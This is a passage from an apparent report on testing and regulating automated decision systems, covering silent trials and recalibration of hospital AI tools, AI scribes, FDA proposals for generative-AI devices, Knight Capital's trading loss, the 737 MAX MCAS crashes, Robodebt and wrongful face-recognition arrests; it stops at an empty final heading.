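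The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data but nobody sees its alerts. The Dutch hospital did this for its premature babies and called it "shadow mode". A silent trial exposes faults in the data feed that old records can hide. It is also the hospital's best chance to measure the tool's accuracy, because alerts that nobody sees can't change the outcome. The Epic results suggest recording whether each alert was right and how long it came before the doctors' own first response.

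The length of the trial depends on how common the condition is. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many patients who have the condition:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If p is about 80% and a margin of eight percentage points is good enough, n is 96. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month will see 96 cases in about six weeks if the condition affects 7% of admitted patients, but will need nearly five months if it affects 2%. Small hospitals will often have to pool their results with similar hospitals.

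A hospital can learn how staff respond to the alerts, which a silent trial can't show, by switching the tool on ward by ward in random order and comparing patients' outcomes with those on wards still waiting for it. Because this comparison counts deaths and complications instead of correct alerts, successful treatment doesn't make the tool look worse.

### Recalibration

When a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the condition. A model trained at a hospital where 7% of patients have the condition will usually overestimate risk at a hospital where only 2% do. If the patients are otherwise similar, engineers can correct the risks using the odds of having the condition, which are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, at the first hospital and 0.02/0.98, or 0.020, at the second. They multiply each patient's predicted odds by 0.020/0.075, which is about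 0.27. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43, which become 0.116, so the corrected risk is about 10%.

In practice, engineers fit the correction to data from local patients, because hospitals usually differ in more than how common the condition is. The hospital also has to choose its own alert threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more patients, and the right balance depends partly on how many staff are free to respond.

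Recalibration of this kind does not change the order in which the model ranks patients. A model that ranks the sicker patient higher only 63% of the time will still do so afterwards, although its predicted percentages will be closer to the actual rates. Such a model needs retraining or replacing.

### Checking each group of patients

An average can hide a tool's poor performance in a minority of patients. If sensitivity is 84% for nine-tenths of the patients with a condition and 44% for the other tenth, the overall figure is still 80%. The hospital therefore has to calculate the rates separately for each group.

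Developers seldom publish results for separate groups of patients. Lin and colleagues found that 60 of 691 device summaries reported any comparison between groups, 17 of them by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. The share of devices with such a comparison rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified 34 trials, of which nine reported results for separate groups and none compared patients by language.

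Hospitals can't easily fill this gap alone. In the example with 20 cases a month, a group that makes up a tenth of patients contributes two a month. Reaching 96 cases in that group would take four years, and the developer would probably have changed the model by then. The developer should do this work because it can pool cases from all its customers. Each hospital should then check that its own patients resemble those in the pool. A hospital that treats many people from a group the developer left out, such as pregnant women, should consider the tool untested for that group.

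### Planning changes in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review. This can discourage companies from improving AI models, since leaving a model alone while the patient population changes is easier than applying again. A company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

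In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks that a plan for changing an AI tool include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan for a sepsis tool might allow yearly retraining on data from new hospitals. The protocol could require at least 78% sensitivity overall and in each large group of patients, and forbid releasing any version that falls short.

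The protocol should test the whole product as hospitals use it. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when a change to one part of the software triggered an old feature in another. Similarly, a new version of a hospital tool could rank patients better and pass its accuracy test, but give everyone slightly higher scores. A ward that kept its old threshold would then get far more alerts.

Repeatedly testing new versions of a tool on the same patients makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who independently tests ten of them has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should therefore include new patients and limit the number of attempts.

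Even a good plan covers only the changes the developer makes. A hospital can also make a model less reliable by buying a new laboratory analyser, altering its admission rules or opening a cancer ward. The hospital should repeat at least a short silent test after any change that affects the model's inputs or the patients it is used on.

### Notes written by AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, has entered medicine largely outside this system. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, and none used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Many companies have kept to administrative tools that do not count as medical devices. "Ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are among the most common.

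An AI scribe can invent a fact or leave one out. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors checked about 13,000 sentences that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts. Of these, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support, and the doctors rated 44% of those errors as major. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%.

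A note may have 30 sentences. At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, 36% of such notes would contain at least one error if the errors were spread at random. The 1.47% figure averages 18 different set-ups, some much better than others, and comes from a company that makes a scribe. It is a reason to test products carefully, but it shouldn't be taken as the error rate of any product on sale in late 2026.

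In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. The doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" and reported one mild safety event.

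The trial relied on doctors to notice the errors. A tired doctor reading a draft may well spot an invented allergy but is less likely to notice that the patient's remark about chest pain is missing. Automation bias makes this worse. With patients' consent, a hospital can have someone compare a random sample of notes with the recordings and count omissions separately from inventions. It should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

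### Medical advice from chatbots

General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the FDA's oversight, although many people ask them about their health. In a case described in 2025, a 60-year-old man who wanted to eat less table salt replaced it with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He was admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer the man received may not have been about diet.

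Draelos and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Provide Unsafe Answers to Patient-Posed Medical Questions*, had doctors grade four 2024 chatbots' answers to 222 questions. The doctors judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Current models are considerably better, so these percentages are out of date. The range still matters because patients had no easy way to know which of the four chatbots was safest.

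Improving a chatbot's medical knowledge may not be enough to help the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they were given the descriptions directly. People who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and some failed to pick the right answer from several the chatbot offered.

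This is mostly faulty integration, since the model could do the task alone but people using it could not. These chatbots were from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions might do much better, but only a test that includes patients could show that.

Generative AI can also catch human errors. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool at 15 clinics in Kenya that reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them about possible mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes, and the clinics had to coach staff to act on the warnings. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also helped run the study. Even so, the study is good evidence that a language model can make care safer when a clinician stays responsible and the tool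 gives warnings only about likely errors.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on how it might regulate these devices. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging the risk of each device function on two axes. The first is how independently the device acts, which is divided into four levels. A non-directive function gives information, such as a risk score. An action-directing function steers the user towards a step, for example by telling a patient to go to an emergency department. At the third level the device acts under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth it acts alone. The second axis is how serious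 the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A device that set insulin doses on its own would rank high on both axes.

The FDA is considering two stages of testing before release, similar to the way doctors qualify. Developers would first run standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. They would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, using past patients' data, a silent trial, actors playing patients or a prospective study. The second stage is essential because a chatbot that does very well in the first could still fail with real users, as Bean and colleagues' results show.

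Many developers build on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. The FDA would still evaluate the finished device. It suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to refer to. This information would help with the first review but not much with later changes, and the FDA also asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates. A device maker can't follow a change control plan for an update it doesn't know about, so its contract with the supplier needs to guarantee advance notice and continued access to the old version during testing.

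RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, supports the two axes but objects that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. The line between giving information and directing action is especially unclear. The Chamber accepts that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and asks for positive criteria with worked examples. The request is fair because, without such criteria, two companies could describe nearly identical chatbots differently.

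The Chamber also fears that abrupt steps in the requirements could lead companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk, and it doesn't want the axes to become a new de facto classification system. Requirements that rise smoothly would avoid the first problem, but they would be harder for companies to predict and for the FDA to enforce. The Chamber's argument that having a human reviewer should lower a device's risk rating needs evidence that reviewers catch the device's errors.

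Lenz raises a more basic problem. A developer needs criteria for an acceptable output before it can test anything, and the paper doesn't explain how to write them for a device that may answer the same question in different ways. A partial answer is to specify what every response must include or avoid. For example, a chatbot could word its reply to a patient with crushing chest pain in many ways, as long as it always tells the patient to call an ambulance.

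Health care providers have focused on who is responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that providers want manufacturers to answer for safety and performance because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices in use produced a similar split, with medical groups wanting manufacturers to do the reporting and manufacturers opposing new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. The providers are right about the model, which only the developer can inspect or retrain. But the hospital chooses the patients, the alert threshold and the staff who respond, and a developer can't test those remotely.

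The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allows for this trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. For rare errors it may be unavoidable, because no affordable trial is large enough to find them. But the trade depends on monitoring that catches errors, and missed cases of sepsis aren't reported automatically. The FDA could reasonably require the company to show, as a condition of early release, that it could detect a specified fall in accuracy within a specified time. This may be hard in the hospital with 20 cases a month, where even a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would mean only four more missed patients each month.

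## Finance and aviation: limits placed around the automated system

Trading software can make more than a thousand trades a second, so a firm may have only minutes to notice a fault, whereas a hospital may take months to notice that a tool has become less accurate. Finance and aviation both put a simpler mechanism between the automated system and the outside world to block or replace any action that goes beyond set limits. Engineers check this mechanism separately, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the main system reaches its decisions. The insulin pump that switches off when glucose is too low is a medical example.

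### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

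Knight's order router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the software. They didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

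In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that engineers meant to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

On the morning of the launch, starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The reused flag then activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent child orders continuously. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders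 were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. When the trading stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It later paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the regulator's market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

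The cause was faulty integration, and a simple check of the eighth server would have caught it. But Knight could not have anticipated every such mistake. Ten months earlier it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing that particular problem. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source.

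### What trading limits would have stopped

The market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if those orders would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or appear erroneous or duplicated. Knight had several limits, but its router could send orders that bypassed them. Some safeguards would also have made little difference.

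| Safeguard | What it does | Likely effect on Knight's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Order-size limit | Blocks any single order that is too large | Little or none: the trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from the market | Limited: the SEC links Knight's trading to price moves above 10% in only 37 of 154 stocks |
| Cumulative check | Compares the total of the child orders with the parent order | Would have stopped each order once it was complete |
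| Firm-wide capital limit | Blocks new orders when the firm's total exposure is too high | Would have stopped the router early |
| Kill switch | Lets staff cancel orders and disconnect a system | Depends on how quickly someone used it |
| Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading after a large fall in an index | None: the index barely moved |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but exceeding it did not block anything. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the limit had been enforced, it would have stopped the router within about a second. A $2 million limit might have been too strict for ordinary trading, but one 100 times higher would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, when the positions were about 3% of their final size. Knight relied on people watching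 a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

European rules now cover most of these gaps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to set limits on an algorithm's orders and positions before they deploy it. They must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router kept sending new ones. Someone also had to disconnect the router, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

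The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, asks firms to check the cumulative total of child orders to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". Knight lacked this check. The briefing also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only give a warning.

This distinction mattered in the May 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, which led ESMA to review these controls. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings in it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

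Trading halts address the separate danger of many firms' systems reacting to one another while each stays within its own limits. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20% they close until the next day. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so its trades largely cancelled out in the index. US exchanges also halt trading in individual shares, which would have been more relevant to Knight. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have mechanisms to manage volatility and to make their members operate kill switches.

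Even a brief trading halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic mechanism paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

### Rules for banks' models and AI

Banks also use models to decide on loans and estimate losses. In April 2026 US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on such models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, describes how a bank should develop, validate and monitor a model. It covers statistical credit models, including those that learned from data, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it,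 so it probably would not cover a router like Knight's. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the expectations that apply to everything they do. On 4 November 2026 the regulator, the OCC, added a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the term a recent executive order uses for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, and its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure increase. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

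This is a sensible principle, and permission limits for AI agents apply it too. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists things a bank "may" do, such as recording which actions an agent can take and testing how to suspend it. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published their own examination questions and risk tiers for AI.

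In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models that banks use for credit, market and counterparty risk. The ECB expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The ECB revised the guide again in June 2026, mainly to remove material on another subject. Whether the guide applies depends on a model's purpose, so it does not cover an AI agent that answers customers' questions.

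A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) explains that since 1 October 2026 banks have been able to make major changes to their credit-risk models soon after submitting a complete application, without waiting for the supervisor's review. The bank's own control staff must first confirm that the new model complies with the rules. The new process makes updates faster but relies more on the bank's internal checks.

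Unlike the American guidance, RTS 6 is binding, and it requires firms to use testing methods that ensure their trading algorithms do not "behave in an unintended manner". ESMA notes that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, and that the AI Act does not currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA says that retraining a machine-learning component is a reason to consider retesting, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. It also asks firms to allow for trading signals produced by generative AI when they set their limits.

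Rules about trading orders seem more durable than rules about models. A limit on a firm's exposure applies whether the order came from a formula, a neural network or a chatbot, but a definition of "model" has to change when a new kind of AI appears.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

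An early version of MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees and needed a signal from a second type of sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for the second signal. If the pilots corrected the tail's position but the first sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds after they stopped. The tail could move just under five degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations without a correction could use up nearly all of that range.

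In Indonesia, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. In Ethiopia, a sensor began giving a false reading of about 75 degrees soon after take-off.

Like the Mars lander's software, MCAS did what its specification required in both crashes. Its flaw also resembles Knight's. Each of Knight's child orders was small and each MCAS command had a maximum, but nothing limited their totals. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted command. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

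The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The limits on its authority matter most because they still protect the aircraft if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

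### Handing control to a verified backup

Blocking an order is enough in trading, but an aircraft must still be flown if its main controller is overridden, so run-time assurance adds a backup. While a complex controller, perhaps a learned one, flies the aircraft, a small monitoring program checks whether the aircraft is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, the program hands control to the backup, which is simple and has been thoroughly verified by engineers. The standards body ASTM published a standard for using this method in drones in 2017.

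The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed v, the handover takes time t, and the backup can reduce the rate of descent by a each second. The height lost before the aircraft levels out is

vt + v²/(2a)

If the aircraft is descending at 50 metres a second, the handover takes one second and the backup slows the descent at 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 50 metres before the backup acts and 125 metres afterwards. The monitor must therefore hand over at least 175 metres above the ground, plus a margin for altimeter error. At 100 metres a second, the minimum height before adding that margin is 600 metres. Engineers can calculate these heights without knowing how the complex controller works.

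The American F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the pilot in the role of the "complex controller". The system continually checks a planned recovery manoeuvre against a map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment when that manoeuvre would still clear the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out during hard turns.

Regulators generally require that failures that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by flight testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Run-time assurance makes the requirement look much easier to meet. If a learned controller heads for danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one such case in a million, the combined rate is one in a billion hours. Engineers can realistically support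 the one-in-a-million figure for simple software by analysing the code and running several million simulations.

But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If one faulty sensor causes both the learned controller and the monitor to fail, the combined failure rate could be close to that sensor's failure rate. The monitor therefore needs its own source of information.

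A monitor can also take over when nothing is wrong. MCAS worked rather like a monitor, changing the aircraft's controls when it detected a dangerous condition, and a false reading caused it to endanger the aircraft. Engineers have to test for unnecessary takeovers as carefully as for missed ones, and limit what the backup can do.

### Certifying learned components

Aviation's usual method of certifying software works badly for neural networks. Under this method, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests run all of that code. A few tests may run every line of a neural network's code without checking much of its behaviour, and nobody can trace its parameters to individual requirements.

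The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than its American counterpart in writing detailed rules. In 2024 it published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The topics include the quality of training data and whether a model performs reliably across its operating conditions. The proposed specifications do not cover fully autonomous systems.

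In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separated "learned" AI, which developers freeze before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and favoured starting with low-risk applications. The distinction is sensible because tests of a frozen model still apply to the model in service. At the end of 2025, neither agency had an established route for certifying a learned system whose failure could bring down an airliner. Run-time assurance could offer one, if regulators accept safety evidence that rests mainly on the backup.

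### Which lessons apply to learned systems

People wrote the rules in the systems involved in the Knight failure and both 737 MAX crashes, and neither system used a learned model. The three events therefore don't show how often learned systems fail, but several of their lessons apply however a system was made. Engineers should limit a system's total effect as well as each action, give the safeguard its own source of information, and test the fallback before they need it. Knight's staff made the problem worse by reverting to an older configuration of the software that nobody had tested.

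Lessons that depend on reading the code are much less useful for neural networks. Knight could have searched for Power Peg and deleted it, but engineers can't remove an unwanted behaviour from a neural network by deleting a line of code. A reviewer could see from the design of MCAS that it relied on one sensor. To find the same weakness in a learned controller, engineers would have to feed it false readings from each sensor in turn and watch what it does. Boeing could write a rule that MCAS acts only once. Retraining a model to act only once would not guarantee that it does, so engineers would have to put the rule outside the model.

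### When stopping is not safe

Limits of this kind work only if someone can describe the unsafe states in advance and the system has a safe alternative. A firm can state its maximum exposure in dollars, and a halt gives staff time to find the fault. But halting also carries risk. A halt would have left Knight owning whatever it had already bought. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after two sharp falls each closed the market for the day. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

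An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a fallback that works early may fail a minute later. The Ethiopian crew followed the recommended response and cut electrical power to the motor that moved the tail. By then the tail was pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel for moving the tail by hand extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

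Describing the unsafe states can be just as difficult. Height above the ground is easy to measure, but a monitor can't keep a driverless car out of a closed lane if the monitor relies on the same software that failed to recognise the cones. Some harms have no boundary between safe and unsafe states. If a lender's model wrongly refuses one applicant in 50, no limit on size, speed or total exposure will block those refusals, because each one looks much like a correct refusal.

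## Benefits and policing: wrong decisions about individuals

Benefits agencies and police forces both act on software output about individuals. Limits on size or speed can't block a false debt or a wrongful arrest, just as they can't block a wrongly refused loan. Mistakes can be very hard to see from outside, and one bad rule can cause the same error for hundreds of thousands of people. Those people may never learn that software was involved, and they often have to prove it wrong themselves.

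### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their income each fortnight, and their payment fell as their income rose. The scheme spread a person's income for the tax year evenly over the fortnights and treated the difference between this average and the reported income as evidence of a debt. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the data for the official inquiry, calls averaging a key flaw. He explains in Austaxpolicy that it assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people with irregular work.

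Suppose a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then studies for the other 13 and claims a benefit. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. (These rules are simplified and the figures invented.)

| Per fortnight | Working | Studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
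| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | $50 |
| False debt | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt is $5,850, or 90% of everything she received, although she reported her income correctly. To disprove it, she needs payslips showing when she earned the money. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from several years earlier.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. LSJ reports that the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

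Robodebt is a clear case of a wrong objective, because a computer that applied the same rule without error would have produced the same debts. It probably counts as unintended behaviour, since officials wanted to recover real overpayments, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division. Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, also applied fixed rules. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. Dutch authorities used machine-learning models to choose whom to investigate for benefits fraud. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that people did not know an algorithm was scoring them and could not see their scores. The authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, and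 the government resigned over it in 2021. Much of the harm came from officials' decisions and harsh repayment rules rather than from the model.

| System | Type | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | A debt that does not exist |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | A false finding of fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model | An innocent family under investigation |
| Police face recognition | Learned model | A lookalike treated as the culprit |

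Researchers study the two types together because in either case the person accused needs the reasons, the evidence and someone who can reverse the decision. The distinction matters more to whoever has to find the fault, since one worked example on paper is enough to show that a rule like Robodebt's is wrong.

### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Face-recognition software uses a machine-learning model to turn each face into a list of numbers. It compares the numbers for a suspect's photo with those for the faces in a database and returns the closest candidates, who may all be innocent.

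A larger database is more likely to contain people who look like the culprit. Britain's Police National Database has more than 19 million custody photos. If facial recognition software wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons (an invented rate), a search for a culprit who was not in the database would still produce about 19 wrong matches. All of them would resemble the culprit, so a detective who compares the photos will often accept a wrong match as correct.

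Maryland detectives did this in the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the case. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to a national email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The detectives compared the photos and got arrest warrants without telling the court about the search. Williams had never visited Maryland, but the detectives did not check this or follow up a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. She spent six months in jail.

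Yu and Wessler list similar oversights in other cases:

| Person arrested | What police missed or did not wait for |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | He had full tattoo sleeves, unlike the suspect |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
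| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

In at least seven cases, police put the person matched by facial recognition software into a photo lineup, and a witness picked that person. The witness's choice is not independent confirmation, because the software had chosen that person for their resemblance to the culprit and the other photos usually showed people who looked less similar. The witness can therefore make the same mistake as the software for the same reason. New York police appear to have followed their own policy when they arrested Trevis Williams, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. A reviewer selected him and the victim picked him out of six photos, which gave police their legal grounds for arrest.

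Counts of these arrests vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine in the United States as of March 2026, while the ACLU article, from the following month, names 14 people. The ACLU's list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky lawsuit is described below, and Jason Vernau of Miami, whom The Washington Post included in an investigation copied in the AI Incident Database. Adding them makes 16, including one arrest in New York. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* notes that New York's Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven such arrests in five years. If the other six are all separate cases, the total is at least 22.

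Even that figure is probably too low. The Post found in 2024 that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after a face match but seldom disclosed the match, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. Without knowing how many arrests follow a match, nobody can calculate what share of them are wrong.

### Testing error rates by group

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition algorithm used with the Police National Database and found that, at certain settings, it could produce false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Police chiefs raised the threshold for reporting a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later, after forces complained, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased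 facial recognition technology*.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how much the higher threshold hindered police, because some of the lost matches were of innocent people. Police would need to compare the number of correct identifications they lost with the number of false ones they avoided.

Testing by group exposed the problem here and pointed to a remedy, but the results have to reach someone who can insist on that remedy. In December 2025 the data protection regulator said it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the government and police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The government has bought a new algorithm, which it expected to start using in 2026, according to Liberty Investigates. The top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in American government tests,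 according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. They still return lookalikes, and several of the Americans wrongly arrested are white.

Group tests can also reveal people whom a system overlooks. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American model that scores children's risk so that social services can help them. The model missed about one in four children who were later separated from their families. It rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children, probably in part because many migrant children lack the identity number needed to appear in the data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

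### Requiring independent evidence

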